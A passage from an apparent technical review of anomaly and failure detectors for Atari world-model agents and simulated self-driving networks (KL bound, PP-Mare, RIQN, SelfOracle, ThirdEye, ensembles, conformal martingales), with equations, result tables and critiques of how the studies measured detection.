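- *Freeway*: the cars become invisible but keep moving, turn black, or jump back to their starting positions and freeze.
- *Seaquest*, in which the player steers a submarine: the enemies disappear, gravity gradually grows stronger, or the oxygen supply becomes unlimited.

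The main text gives 300 episodes for each changed game, while the appendix gives 50,000 steps. These figures conflict for changes that begin at step 300, since 300 such episodes would take more than 90,000 steps.

### The KL bound

The agents learned with DreamerV2, which first trains a world model and then trains a policy on the model's predictions. At each step, the world model turns the current image x and a summary h of everything before it into a code z of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values.

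The world model produces two probability distributions over this code. One, p(z|h), is a prediction from the history alone. The other, p(z|h,x), also uses the image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a distribution Q stands in for a distribution P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) ln [P(z)/Q(z)].

The divergence between p(z|h,x) and p(z|h) is never negative, and it is zero when the two are identical. Training pushes it down, so the image should bring little surprise during ordinary play. A simple detector could raise an alarm whenever the divergence exceeded a fixed value, but someone would have to choose that value.

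Zollicoffer and colleagues compare it instead with two other divergences from the same model at the same step. To get them, they replace the history with an empty one, h₀. The detector raises no alarm as long as

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)].

Moving the last term to the left shows that the loss from dropping the image plus the loss from dropping the history must not exceed the loss from dropping both.

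An example with one variable shows how it works. Suppose that with both image and history, the model gives probability 1 to one particular value of the code. Each divergence is then just −ln of the probability that the more limited distribution gives to that value, and the condition becomes

p(history alone) × p(image alone) ≥ p(neither).

With neither input, suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over the 32 values, which gives 1/32, or about 0.031. Three cases are possible:

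- In ordinary play, the history alone gives the value a probability of 0.9 and the image alone gives 0.8. The product is 0.72, far above 0.031, so there is no alarm.
- Invisible cars make the history a poor guide. If its probability drops to 0.02 while the image alone still gives 0.8, the product is 0.016 and the detector raises an alarm.
- A strange image can be uninformative by itself. If it gives 0.02 and the history gives 0.9, the product is 0.018, which also triggers an alarm. Here the right-hand side of the original inequality is negative, so no divergence on the left could satisfy it.

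The right-hand side is in effect a threshold that the model recalculates at every step, so the method needs no tuning. Tuning a threshold properly would require some examples of the changes to come, which nobody has in advance. The drawback is that users can't adjust the balance between speed and false alarms, for example by accepting slower detection to get fewer interruptions.

The inequality is also a heuristic. Its derivation assumes a perfectly trained and correctly specified model, and KL divergences don't obey the triangle inequality that holds for ordinary distances. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can therefore fail even when the game hasn't changed.

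### Comparing images, and adding up errors

PP-Mare, a simpler detector from the same researchers, compares pictures. The world model can turn a code back into an image, so it can draw the screen it predicted from the history and the screen it reconstructs after receiving the real one. PP-Mare averages the absolute difference over all N pixels and raises an alarm above a threshold λ:

(1/N) Σ |predicted pixel − reconstructed pixel| > λ.

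Averaging over pixels weights objects by size, regardless of their importance. If an object that covers 1% of the screen vanishes, the average changes by only a hundredth of the contrast between the object and its background. The threshold also needs tuning, and the chosen values ranged from 0.5 for Kangaroo and Freeway to 2 for Boxing.

Danesh and Fern introduced the detector RIQN (Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network) alongside their control-task benchmark. It adapts a network from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that modelled the distribution of an agent's future rewards. Danesh and Fern use it to predict observations instead, add a memory of earlier steps, and train it by ordinary supervised learning. Given a fraction such as 0.9, it outputs the value that a feature of the next observation should stay below with 90% probability. Feeding in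 random fractions produces random samples from the predicted distribution.

In the Atari test, Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an ensemble of five such networks on a million ordinary transitions. For each feature of the observation, the anomaly score is the average distance between the networks' samples and the value that actually occurs. A cumulative-sum test then looks for persistent errors. In its standard form, it keeps a running total

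Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + scoreₜ − drift)

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With a drift of 0.5, a threshold of 2 and scores of 0.4, 0.6, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.3, the total goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.8, 1.8 and 2.6. The alarm comes at the fifth step even though no single score reached 2.

Both the drift and the threshold need tuning. The test also runs separately on every feature, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of features. If any one of 1,000 independent features can trigger the alarm, and each does so wrongly at 0.1% of steps, false alarms occur at 63% of steps. Neighbouring pixels aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the method is still much harder to use on images than on the control tasks where Danesh and Fern tested it.

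### Results on the four games

The table gives the AUROC, followed by the average delay in steps. Zollicoffer and colleagues tuned PP-Mare and RIQN for each game, which should favour them over the KL bound.

| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm | 0.708; 52.6 | 0.605; 22.5 | 0.505; 347.5 |
| Boxing, places swapped | ≥0.99; ≤0.01 | 0.915; 6.3 | 0.380; 509.3 |
| Boxing, identical boxers | ≥0.99; ≤0.01 | 0.862; 5.4 | 0.401; 103.1 |
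| Kangaroo, different floor | 0.787; 9.9 | 0.281; 85.2 | 0.541; 166.3 |
| Kangaroo, hardest setting | ≥0.99; ≤0.01 | ≥0.99; 42.5 | ≥0.99; 94.2 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys | ≥0.99; 0.96 | 0.937; 41.3 | 0.710; 93.1 |
| Freeway, invisible cars | ≥0.99; ≤0.01 | ≥0.99; 2.3 | 0.938; 2.9 |
| Freeway, black cars | ≥0.99; ≤0.01 | ≥0.99; 1.8 | ≥0.99; 2.6 |
| Freeway, frozen cars | 0.985; ≤0.01 | 0.931; 2.6 | 0.980; 0.5 |
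| Seaquest, no enemies | 0.962; 0.2 | 0.678; 111.6 | 0.272; 45.3 |
| Seaquest, gravity | 0.949; 45.8 | 0.882; 24.1 | 0.390; 157.3 |
| Seaquest, unlimited oxygen | ≥0.99; ≤0.01 | 0.938; 3.7 | 0.701; 16.0 |

False positive rates come from the unaltered games:

| Game | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | ≤0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Kangaroo | ≤0.01 | ≤0.01 | 0.39 |
| Freeway | ≤0.01 | ≤0.01 | 0.24 |
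| Seaquest | ≤0.01 | ≤0.01 | 0.43 |

The KL bound has or ties for the highest AUROC on all twelve changes. It also runs about 500 times faster than RIQN, which computes a score for every feature and every sample. An average delay of 0.01 steps over 300 episodes means at most three steps of delay in total, so the detector almost always reacted to the first altered frame.

Zollicoffer and colleagues computed the AUROC from only the left-hand side of the inequality, which is the surprise without its moving threshold. The AUROC therefore supports surprise as an anomaly score, while the evidence for the tuning-free rule comes from the delays and false positive rates. Even a 1% false positive rate would mean frequent interruptions, since Atari agents usually act 15 times a second.

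Several AUROCs are below 0.5, so ordinary states tended to score higher than altered ones. RIQN may have scored only 0.272 on Seaquest without enemies because enemies are among the hardest things on the screen to predict, so removing them lowers the prediction error. An alarm that responds only to large errors is badly suited to the many HackAtari variants that simplify the game.

False alarms can also make a detector look fast. If a detector raises false alarms independently at 4% of steps, the first one after any moment comes about 24 steps later on average. PP-Mare had this false positive rate on Boxing, and its delay after the arm stopped working was 22.5 steps, so it may seem faster than the KL bound only because of its false alarms. RIQN's delays of 2.9 and 2.6 steps for invisible and black cars in Freeway are also close to the 3 steps that a false positive rate of 24% would produce.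 By contrast, the KL bound's delay of 52.6 steps in Boxing is well below the 99 or more that its false alarms alone would produce.

The same arithmetic predicts a delay of about 5 steps for RIQN on Boxing, but the reported delay is 347.5. RIQN's false alarms may come in long runs, separated by stretches without any. Or the measure may include alarms that came too early, since Zollicoffer and colleagues define it as how many steps a detector is off from the true time.

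### When does a rule change become observable?

A boxer with a disabled arm looks normal until it tries to punch with that arm. No detector that relies on the screen and the agent's actions could notice the change any sooner. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore start the clock at the moment when a change first becomes observable, and that moment depends on the change:

- Most changes start at a fixed step: 100 in Freeway, 300 for most of the others, and 500 for unlimited oxygen.
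- The clock for the missing monkeys starts when the monkeys would be fully on the screen, and the one for Seaquest's missing enemies follows the same principle.
- In one-armed Boxing, the clock starts when the agent first attempts to use the disabled arm.

The delay from the overwrite to the alarm thus has two parts. The agent's policy determines how long the change stays hidden, and the detector determines how long the alarm takes after that. If the arm stops working at step 300, the agent first tries to use it at step 340 and the alarm comes at step 393, the detector's delay is 53 steps but the operator has waited 93. The published figure covers only the detector's part. This is a fairer measure of the detector, but it leaves out the time before the agent tries to use the broken arm, which may make the operator's wait far longer if the agent rarely uses that arm.

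Delays are also hard to compare across changes because deciding when a change becomes observable takes judgement. Gravity in Seaquest increases gradually from step 300, so the first altered frames are almost identical to ordinary ones. Part of the KL bound's 45.8-step delay there may have passed before the effect was large enough to detect. The 52.6-step delay in Boxing is counted from a definite event, a failed attempt to punch, and lasts about 3.5 seconds at 15 steps a second.

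The labels affect the AUROC in a similar way. In one-armed Boxing, every step after the first attempted punch counts as OOD, even when the agent is only moving around. If the missing arm matters on a share f of these steps, a detector that recognises those perfectly and scores the rest like ordinary steps would have an AUROC of 0.5 + f/2. An AUROC of 0.708 could therefore mean that the detector is perfect and the arm matters on 42% of the steps. It could also come from a mediocre detector, and distinguishing the two cases would require labels for individual punches.

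Kangaroo's change of floor may have the same problem. The jump itself is abnormal, but every later step also counts as OOD. If the usual rules apply after the jump, the kangaroo is then standing on a floor it may well have visited in training.

Some rule changes also cause a sudden jump on screen. HackAtari's version of unlimited oxygen holds the oxygen gauge at 100%. If the test used that version, the gauge would have jumped to full at step 500, which would explain why the KL bound detected the change at once. Without the jump, the change should be hard to notice, because the gauge drains slowly and a few steps without draining look normal. The frozen cars in Freeway also jump to new positions before they stop. In both cases, the detector may have reacted to the jump rather than to the new rule.

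### Other world models on Freeway

Zollicoffer and colleagues repeated the Freeway test with two other kinds of world model, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS uses a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to predict a sequence of image codes. DIAMOND uses a diffusion model, which generates the next image directly by gradually removing noise.

| World model and detector | Invisible cars | Black cars | Frozen cars |
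|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2, KL bound | ≥0.99; ≤0.01 | ≥0.99; ≤0.01 | 0.985; ≤0.01 |
| Transformer, KL bound | 0.771; 8.4 | 0.876; 2.8 | 0.681; 13.4 |
| Diffusion, PP-Mare | 0.978; ≤0.01 | 0.977; ≤0.01 | 0.988; ≤0.01 |

All three had false positive rates of at most 0.01. The transformer version was clearly weaker, and Zollicoffer and colleagues link this to a known difficulty of IRIS on Freeway, where its training data contain too few examples of some states. They also had to improvise the bound for IRIS, because it has no single summary of the history to blank out. They switched off its stored memory of earlier steps and used a vector of zeros in place of a missing image. The weaker results could come from the architecture, the training data or the improvised bound.

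The diffusion model has no latent code to compare, so its row shows PP-Mare, which compares images. PP-Mare reacted faster with the diffusion model than with DreamerV2, where its delays were about two steps. The KL bound's strong Atari results therefore come from a single world model, while image comparison worked with two, at least on one fairly easy game.

### Are the harmful changes the easy ones to detect?

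The score and detection results together suggest that the changes that are easiest to detect are not the ones that lower an agent's score most. Turning Freeway's cars black lowered PPO's score only from 31 to 25, yet all three detectors separated black cars from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Swapping the boxers' places left IMPALA's score unchanged at 94, but the KL bound detected the swap immediately. In Delfosse and colleagues' experiments, disabling one arm lowered a PPO agent's score from 90.9 to 1.9, and this was the hardest of the twelve changes for the KL bound to detect. An agent trained with one arm scored 82.2, so most of the loss came from the first agent not having been trained that way, rather than from the handicap itself.

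The comparison is indirect because the scores come from PPO and IMPALA agents, while the detection results come from DreamerV2 agents. Recording the agent's score during the detection runs would make it direct, because researchers could then check each alarm against both a shift label and a failure label.

The policy's uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spreads probability over possible actions, would take less computation to use as a signal. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared this uncertainty with the world model's surprise at different stages of training and found only a weak relationship, whether or not the detector had raised an alarm. The policy's action probabilities can therefore stay as concentrated as before while the world model's predictions fail.

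## Udacity simulator: predicting when a driving network will leave the road

On Atari, researchers mostly judged detectors by whether they flagged a changed game, regardless of the agent's score. SelfOracle is instead meant to warn when a particular simulated car is about to crash or leave the road. Stocco and Calzana released it as a preprint in 2019 and published it at a software engineering conference in 2020. Later researchers reused its modified simulator and some of its recordings.

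### Three networks, three tracks and bad weather

Three publicly available networks steered the cars using camera images. Epoch and Nvidia's DAVE-2 choose a steering angle from a single image, while Chauffeur uses features of the previous 100 images. To collect training data, Stocco and Calzana drove ten laps of each of three tracks in sunshine, in both directions and at no more than 30 miles an hour, which gave 124,638 images. The Lake and Jungle tracks came with the simulator, and Stocco and Calzana added Mountain. After training, each network could drive several laps in sunshine without a failure.

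They then added a generator of unexpected conditions. One component moves the sun and moon so that a full day passes in 60 seconds, with matching changes in shadows and sky. Another surrounds the car with particles, emitting 100 to 10,000 a second for rain, 100 to 2,000 for fog, and 100 to 800 for snow. The intensity rises and falls gradually, so the car can encounter each part of a track in both light and heavy weather. Each network drove two laps of each track in eight conditions: sunshine, the day and night cycle, rain, fog, snow, and each kind of weather combined with the cycle. These 72 runs produced 778,592 images.

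The simulator labels failures automatically. Its game engine detects when objects touch, so if the car touches anything other than the road, the simulator records a crash or a departure from the road. It then moves the car to the next marker on the track and continues the run. Stocco and Calzana collected 765 failures this way, without anyone having to judge whether a given steering angle was wrong. That would be difficult to judge, because a car can recover from one poor angle but not from a long series of them.

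### From reconstruction error to an alarm

SelfOracle uses only the camera image and needs no access to the driving network. An autoencoder trained on the sunny images compresses and restores each new one, and the anomaly score is the mean squared difference over all N pixel values:

d(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Stocco and Calzana compared four autoencoders, ranging from one with a single hidden layer to a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns a probability distribution over its compressed codes. A fifth network, an LSTM, uses its memory to predict the current image from the preceding ones. SelfOracle averages the error over the last k images before comparing it with the threshold, because one strange image rarely affects the driving.

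To set the threshold, they fitted a Gamma distribution to the errors from sunny driving. It covers only positive numbers, has a long right tail, and has the density

f(d) = βᵅ dᵅ⁻¹ exp(−βd) / Γ(α).

The fitted curve extends beyond the largest observed error, so it gives an estimated false alarm rate even for a threshold that no sunny error exceeds. Counting the errors above such a threshold would give an estimate of zero, which is unreliable. For the VAE on DAVE-2's images, the best fit was α = 15 and β = 392, which gives an average error of 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.065 for 1%.

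The theoretical argument for this curve is weaker than the practical one. It is that if each pixel's error is normally distributed, the squared errors add up to a Gamma distribution. If thousands of these errors were independent and similar in size, α would be half their number. An α of 15 corresponds to only about 30 independent errors, so the pixel errors must be correlated or differ greatly in size. The curve can still describe the total well, but the fit has to be checked for each detector.

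### Which alarms count as correct

SelfOracle's scoring divides each recording into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. Suppose the car crashes at frame 1,000:

- Frames 950 to 999 are the reaction period, in which a driver or backup system would have to act. Alarms here count neither for nor against the detector.
- Frames 920 to 949 are the anomalous window. An alarm here is a correct prediction, and silence is a miss.
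- Frames 919 and earlier form normal windows, counted backwards in blocks of 30. An alarm in one of these is false.
- Frames 1,001 to 1,060 are the healing period, which the scoring ignores while the car gets back on course.

At the simulator's 10 to 12 frames a second, a correct warning has to come roughly four to eight seconds before the crash. A detector that first raises an alarm at frame 970, less than three seconds before the crash, counts as having missed the failure. A failure that follows too soon after another gets no anomalous window, which may explain why the results cover only 526 windows before failures rather than 765.

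### Results and the comparison with DeepRoad

For comparison, Stocco and Calzana used DeepRoad, an earlier method for rejecting unsuitable driving images. It passes each image through a network trained on ordinary photographs, reduces the resulting features to three numbers, and measures the distance to the closest training images. The original code wasn't available, so they wrote their own version and gave it 3,000 training images instead of the original 600.

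The table combines results for all three driving networks. The target is the false alarm rate the threshold was meant to produce in sunshine.

| Detector and target | Failures predicted | False positive rate, altered conditions | False positive rate, sunshine | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5% | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| VAE, 1% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32.2% |
| Simple autoencoder, 5% | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 29.8% |
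| LSTM, 5% | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 31.5% |
| DeepRoad, 5% | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 12.1% |

The preprint's introduction reports the headline 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the false alarm rate at the threshold that produced the 77% was 4.6%. The published version leaves out the 1% figure.

The Gamma curve worked well for the VAE and the simple autoencoder but not for the LSTM. The LSTM ranked the windows almost as well as the VAE, with an AUROC of 0.915 against 0.924. But its threshold was evidently far too high, because it never raised an alarm in sunshine, where the target alarm rate was 5%, and it missed nine in ten failures.

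The false positive rates in altered conditions can understate how much of the time a detector was in alarm, because the scoring counts a run of consecutive false alarms only once. There were 16,242 normal windows in total, based on the results of another autoencoder that raised no alarms at the 1% target. At the 5% target, the VAE raised no alarm in 7,622 of these windows. Its table entry includes 1,027 false alarms, which leaves 7,593 windows unaccounted for. If these all continued an earlier alarm, as the counting rule implies, the VAE was in alarm during 53% of normal windows, and an average false alarm lasted about 23 seconds.

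A detector that raised alarms at random in 53% of windows would predict 53% of the failures, so the VAE's 77% is clearly better than chance. By the same calculation, DeepRoad raised alarms in 28% of normal windows, and its 33% detection rate is barely above chance. SelfOracle therefore still outperforms DeepRoad, but its published AUROC is too high. A detector with 77% detection and 53% false positives at one threshold cannot have an AUROC above 0.88 when every window is counted.

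Long alarms also help explain the claim that SelfOracle predicts failures up to six seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana varied the length of the reaction period and found that performance hardly fell, even at 60 frames. They warn that this may be partly because the weather in their tests changed smoothly and the tracks nearly always contained something unusual. The rain or fog changes by at most about a fifth of its range in six seconds, so an image from six seconds before a crash is nearly as strange as one from just before it. The early warning may reflect persistent bad weather more than any sign of the particular crash.

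### Teaching the detector what the car can handle

SelfOracle raises a false alarm when the autoencoder reconstructs a scene badly but the driving network can still handle it. Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, attributed the high false alarm rate mainly to scenes that are rare in the training data. To find these scenes, their system stores an image as a likely false alarm if the reconstruction error is above the threshold but the car is close to the centre of the road (within 1.5 metres on Lake and Mountain, and within 0.5 metres on Jungle).

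The autoencoder then retrains with more weight on the images it reconstructed worst. An alternative measure of driving quality uses the driving network's uncertainty instead of the car's position. Stocco and Tonella report far fewer false alarms with no loss in failure prediction.

Retraining also changes what the score means. Before retraining, a high error means that an image looks unlike sunny driving. Afterwards, images of light rain may score low because one particular network drove through them safely. If that network is replaced, a low score may not indicate safe conditions for the new one.

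### Attention maps and faulty driving networks

A car can also fail in perfectly familiar surroundings if its network is badly trained. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, looked for signs of trouble inside the driving network. Their detector computes an attention map, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle f(x):

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x.

ThirdEye averages this map over 20 noisy copies of the image to reduce random fluctuations. On a normal stretch of road, the sensitive pixels cluster around the lane edges, but before a failure many may lie in the background. ThirdEye can compute a score from the average intensity of the maps, the change from one map to the next, or the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from sunny driving.

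The tests ran DAVE-2 in three sets of laps. The first set, 21 laps in severe conditions, combined bad weather with darkness or an overcast sky. The second, 30 laps in milder conditions, had rain, fog or snow at ten different strengths under a bright sky. In the third, deliberately damaged versions of DAVE-2 drove 20 laps in sunshine. The damage imitated common development errors, such as wrong labels in the training data or a poorly chosen learning rate. These versions caused about two-thirds of the 349 failures.

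The scoring was more lenient about timing than SelfOracle's. It looked for alarms in one-second windows one, two and three seconds before each failure. It also used F3, a version of F1 that gives recall much more weight:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall).

A detector scores 77% if it predicts every failure but three out of four of its alarms are false, or if it raises no false alarms but misses a quarter of the failures.

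With scores based on changes in the maps, ThirdEye predicted 99% of failures at 44% precision, while SelfOracle predicted 86% at 31% precision. The average F3 was 85% for ThirdEye and 57% for SelfOracle, though the 57% may be too low. For SelfOracle in severe weather, Stocco and colleagues report a precision of 23%, a recall of 87% and an F3 of 33%, but the F3 calculated from that precision and recall is about 68%. Averaging over different kinds of weather could cause a gap, but is unlikely to cause one this large unless the results were very uneven.

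The damaged networks matter because they can fail on familiar images. In one case, a damaged DAVE-2 approached a right-hand bend in sunshine and drove straight on. ThirdEye's score had risen above its threshold a few seconds earlier. SelfOracle's score did so only once the car was off the road, because the view had not looked unusual until then.

SelfOracle predicted 74% of the damaged networks' failures when it scored each window by the highest error in it, but only 24% when it used the average error.

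### Uncertainty from dropout and ensembles

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested two ways of measuring a driving network's uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout processes the same image many times, switching off random units in the network each time, and measures how much the steering angle varies. A deep ensemble measures the disagreement between several networks, which this study trained on the same data from different random starting points. For example, if five networks output steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, the average is 2 and the variance is 0.4, while outputs of −5, −1, 0, 6 and 10 degrees have the same average but a variance of 28.4.

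They ran both methods on the same three benchmarks, this time with 265 failures, and tested SelfOracle and ThirdEye again. The table gives F3 as a percentage, averaged over the three warning times. The 2022 column shows the earlier results, and the last column shows the computing time per image.

| Detector | All, 2022 | All, 2024 | Severe weather | Milder weather | Damaged networks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
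| SelfOracle | 57 | 75 | 92 | 76 | 57 | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 85 | 66 | 66 | 47 | 84 | Over 100 times the ensemble's |
| Dropout, 32 passes | – | 76 | 71 | 67 | 90 | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | – | 90 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | – | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 17.7 ms |

Ensembles gave the best overall results, and five networks did nearly as well as fifty. The larger ensemble mainly reduced false alarms, raising precision from 78% to 96%. Performance fell when predicting failures further ahead. The ensemble of fifty predicted every failure one second ahead but 84% of them three seconds ahead. The researchers consider three seconds sufficient to avoid a failure at 30 miles an hour, so the one-second result has less practical value.

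SelfOracle and ThirdEye ranked in the opposite order in the two studies. Grewal and colleagues matched the window length to each recording's frame rate, whereas the earlier studies used a fixed number of frames. They also tried five thresholds for every detector and reported the one that worked best on the benchmark, which nobody could know in advance. The choice of threshold probably matters little for the ensembles, which did well at all five, but dropout did worse at the stricter ones.

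The near-perfect precision is also based on too little normal driving to measure a low false alarm rate. Both studies describe false positives as alarms on sunny laps, but there were only three such laps, and the studies appear to have used the same laps to set the thresholds. Confusingly, both also say that they measured precision in anomalous conditions.

Access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee better predictions. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared monitors trained on the internal features of two other driving systems with monitors that had no such access. For a network that maps lanes, the internal features gave an AUROC of 0.780, while the network's output alone gave 0.825. For a route planner, the internal features gave 0.868, while the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path together gave 0.924. Unlike SelfOracle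 and ThirdEye, these monitors learned from labelled failures, so the result doesn't refute ThirdEye, but it does show that even a successful internal monitor should be compared with a good external one.

Newer failure predictors use CARLA instead, where cars must handle traffic as well as stay in lane. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded positions and movements to predict which nearby vehicles or pedestrians the car might hit, then focuses further tests on those encounters. This tool exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor. *EvoEye* (2026) pairs CARLA with Apollo, a complete driving system, and scores its safety monitor on single frames and whole scenarios.

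### The cost of failure labels

SelfOracle's false positive rate rose from 4.6% in sunshine to 11.9% in altered conditions, largely because failure labels count an alarm as false if no failure follows. All 16,242 normal windows in the altered runs had unusual light or weather. If the labels marked that shift instead, the VAE's alarms in those windows would be correct, and the 7,622 windows where it raised no alarm would be misses. Some of those 7,622 windows came when the rain or fog was lightest, so shift labels would need a rule for how much rain or fog counts as a shift.

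The labels also depend on which network is driving. On the same tracks and in the same conditions, 196 of DAVE-2's windows preceded a failure, compared with 209 of Epoch's and 121 of Chauffeur's. The VAE predicted more of Chauffeur's failures than of DAVE-2's, with a lower false positive rate, but its precision was 20% for Chauffeur and 33% for DAVE-2. Chauffeur failed less often, so fewer alarms could be correct, which means that improving the driving network can lower the same detector's precision.

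This dependence creates a problem for the ensemble results. Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks to measure uncertainty, and they appear to have run these on existing recordings of the original or damaged DAVE-2 driving, so the uncertainty comes from different networks than the one that failed. In the recordings of damaged networks, healthy networks may disagree because the car is already in an odd position on the road. That could still be a useful warning, but it isn't evidence that uncertainty can be detected in the faulty network itself. A closed-loop test with the ensemble driving would show whether its uncertainty predicts its own failures.

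The same driving network can receive different failure labels in different simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane on short stretches before a left turn in the BeamNG simulator, which counted as a failure, but it stayed in its lane in the other simulators. Grewal and colleagues list physical test vehicles among their future work.

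None of these Udacity studies had the car brake or hand over control after an alarm, so they don't show how many of the correctly predicted failures could have been prevented. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested this on a different navigation task. It repeated 85 simulated runs that had ended in a collision after an alarm, this time with the vehicle braking fully from the moment of the alarm. The vehicle avoided the collision in 82 of them. The experiment didn't compare this with braking at other times, which might have prevented many of the same collisions.

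## CARLA: heavier rain and altered vehicle dynamics

The Udacity studies scored a detector by whether it warned of a crash. Several CARLA benchmarks instead use shift labels. They change one simulator setting, such as the amount of rain or the car's acceleration, and measure how soon the detector reacts.

### An emergency brake in the rain

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a test of this kind around an emergency braking system. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h starts about 100 metres behind a stopped car. A neural network estimates the distance between them from the camera image 20 times a second, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning uses that estimate and the moving car's speed to choose the braking force. The policy is meant to stop the car one to three metres short of the stopped one.

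CARLA's rain setting runs from 0 to 100. The distance network and the detectors were trained on levels from 0 to 20, so anything above 20 counts as OOD. Each test episode begins at a level between 0 and 10. After 10 to 30 frames, the rain starts to increase by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame, and it levels off between frames 90 and 110. The rain went above 20 in 92 of the 200 episodes and stayed within the training range in the rest.

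The rain changes only the camera image, not the tyres' grip, but it can still cause a crash. In one OOD episode, the distance error grew from its usual half a metre to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the obstacle. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) found that a later CARLA release drew rain as thick, dark grey streaks, while real streaks are thin and light. A detector may therefore learn to react to something that no real camera would record.

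Cai and Koutsoukos tested two detectors. One uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), as SelfOracle did. It samples several codes for each frame, decodes each one into an image, and scores that image by its squared difference from the frame. The other uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), in which a network φ learns to map ordinary images as close as possible to a fixed centre c. The score of an image z is the squared distance ‖φ(z) − c‖².

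### From a score to a p-value

Like the conformal version of MDX, both detectors use inductive conformal detection. They compare each new frame's score with the scores of a calibration set of 2,040 ordinary images, which are separate from the 8,160 used for training. The frame's p-value is the share of calibration images that score at least as high. If 20 of the 2,040 do, the p-value is about 0.01.

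For ordinary frames that are exchangeable with the calibration images, p-values are roughly uniform between 0 and 1, so about 1% of these frames have p-values below 0.01. At 20 frames a second, raising an alarm for each one would produce far too many false alarms, so Cai and Koutsoukos combine many p-values before raising an alarm.

### Adding up small p-values

A martingale combines the p-values into a single number, which works like the capital of a gambler betting that a shift has occurred. The capital starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, so three in a row raise it from 1 to 125. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71, so about 14 of those bring it from 125 back down to 1.

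The bet is fair, because the factor averages exactly 1 when p-values are uniform:

∫₀¹ 0.5 p^(−0.5) dp = 1.

If the p-values are independent and uniform, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), for example, uses an α of 0.001 and raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1,000, so the chance of any false alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long the monitoring lasts. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid choosing a single ε by averaging the capital over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

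This lifetime guarantee makes late shifts slow to detect, because the capital shrinks during ordinary frames. With ε = 0.5, the capital's natural logarithm falls by about 0.19 per ordinary frame. After 4,000 frames, or 200 seconds, it would be near −770, and a run of p-values of 0.01 would need about 480 frames, or 24 seconds, to return the capital to 1. Adaptive betting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) measured a roughly ninefold increase in one such method's median delay when the shift came after 4,000 ordinary samples.

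Cai and Koutsoukos avoid the problem by limiting the influence of earlier frames. Their SVDD detector multiplies only the factors from the last N frames. Their VAE detector computes a separate martingale from each frame's N reconstructions and adds its logarithm to a cumulative sum that can't fall below zero, like the one used with RIQN on Atari. Both detectors can react quickly late in a drive, but neither keeps the lifetime guarantee.

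### Why video frames strain the guarantee

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that shifts are detected. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that even a drastic shift can leave the p-values uniform. For example, if a shift moves images to the opposite side of the SVDD centre, at the same distance, their scores don't change.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which consecutive video frames lack, as Atari frames do. Suppose a road sign stays in view for one second, or 20 frames, and 5% of the calibration images score at least as high as those frames. Each frame then has a p-value of 0.05 and multiplies the capital by 2.24, so together they multiply it by 9.8 million. That would be very strong evidence of a shift if the frames were independent, but here a single ordinary sign produces it. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's ordinary episodes, the VAE reconstructed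 a speed limit sign badly, which raised the detector's score for a while.

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a running martingale would keep increasing even on ordinary input because frames are correlated in time. They argue that the frames in a short window differ mainly by random noise, so they can be treated as exchangeable. The frames may be exchangeable with each other, but they also need to be exchangeable with the calibration images, which come from many different moments. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that weather also persists for minutes, so the conditions in a test aren't a random draw from the calibration data.

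The VAE detector has a similar problem within a single frame. If a frame is slightly unusual, all its reconstructions tend to score high together. Ten p-values of 0.1 multiply the capital by about 98, even though they all come from one frame and a tenth of ordinary frames would score at least as high.

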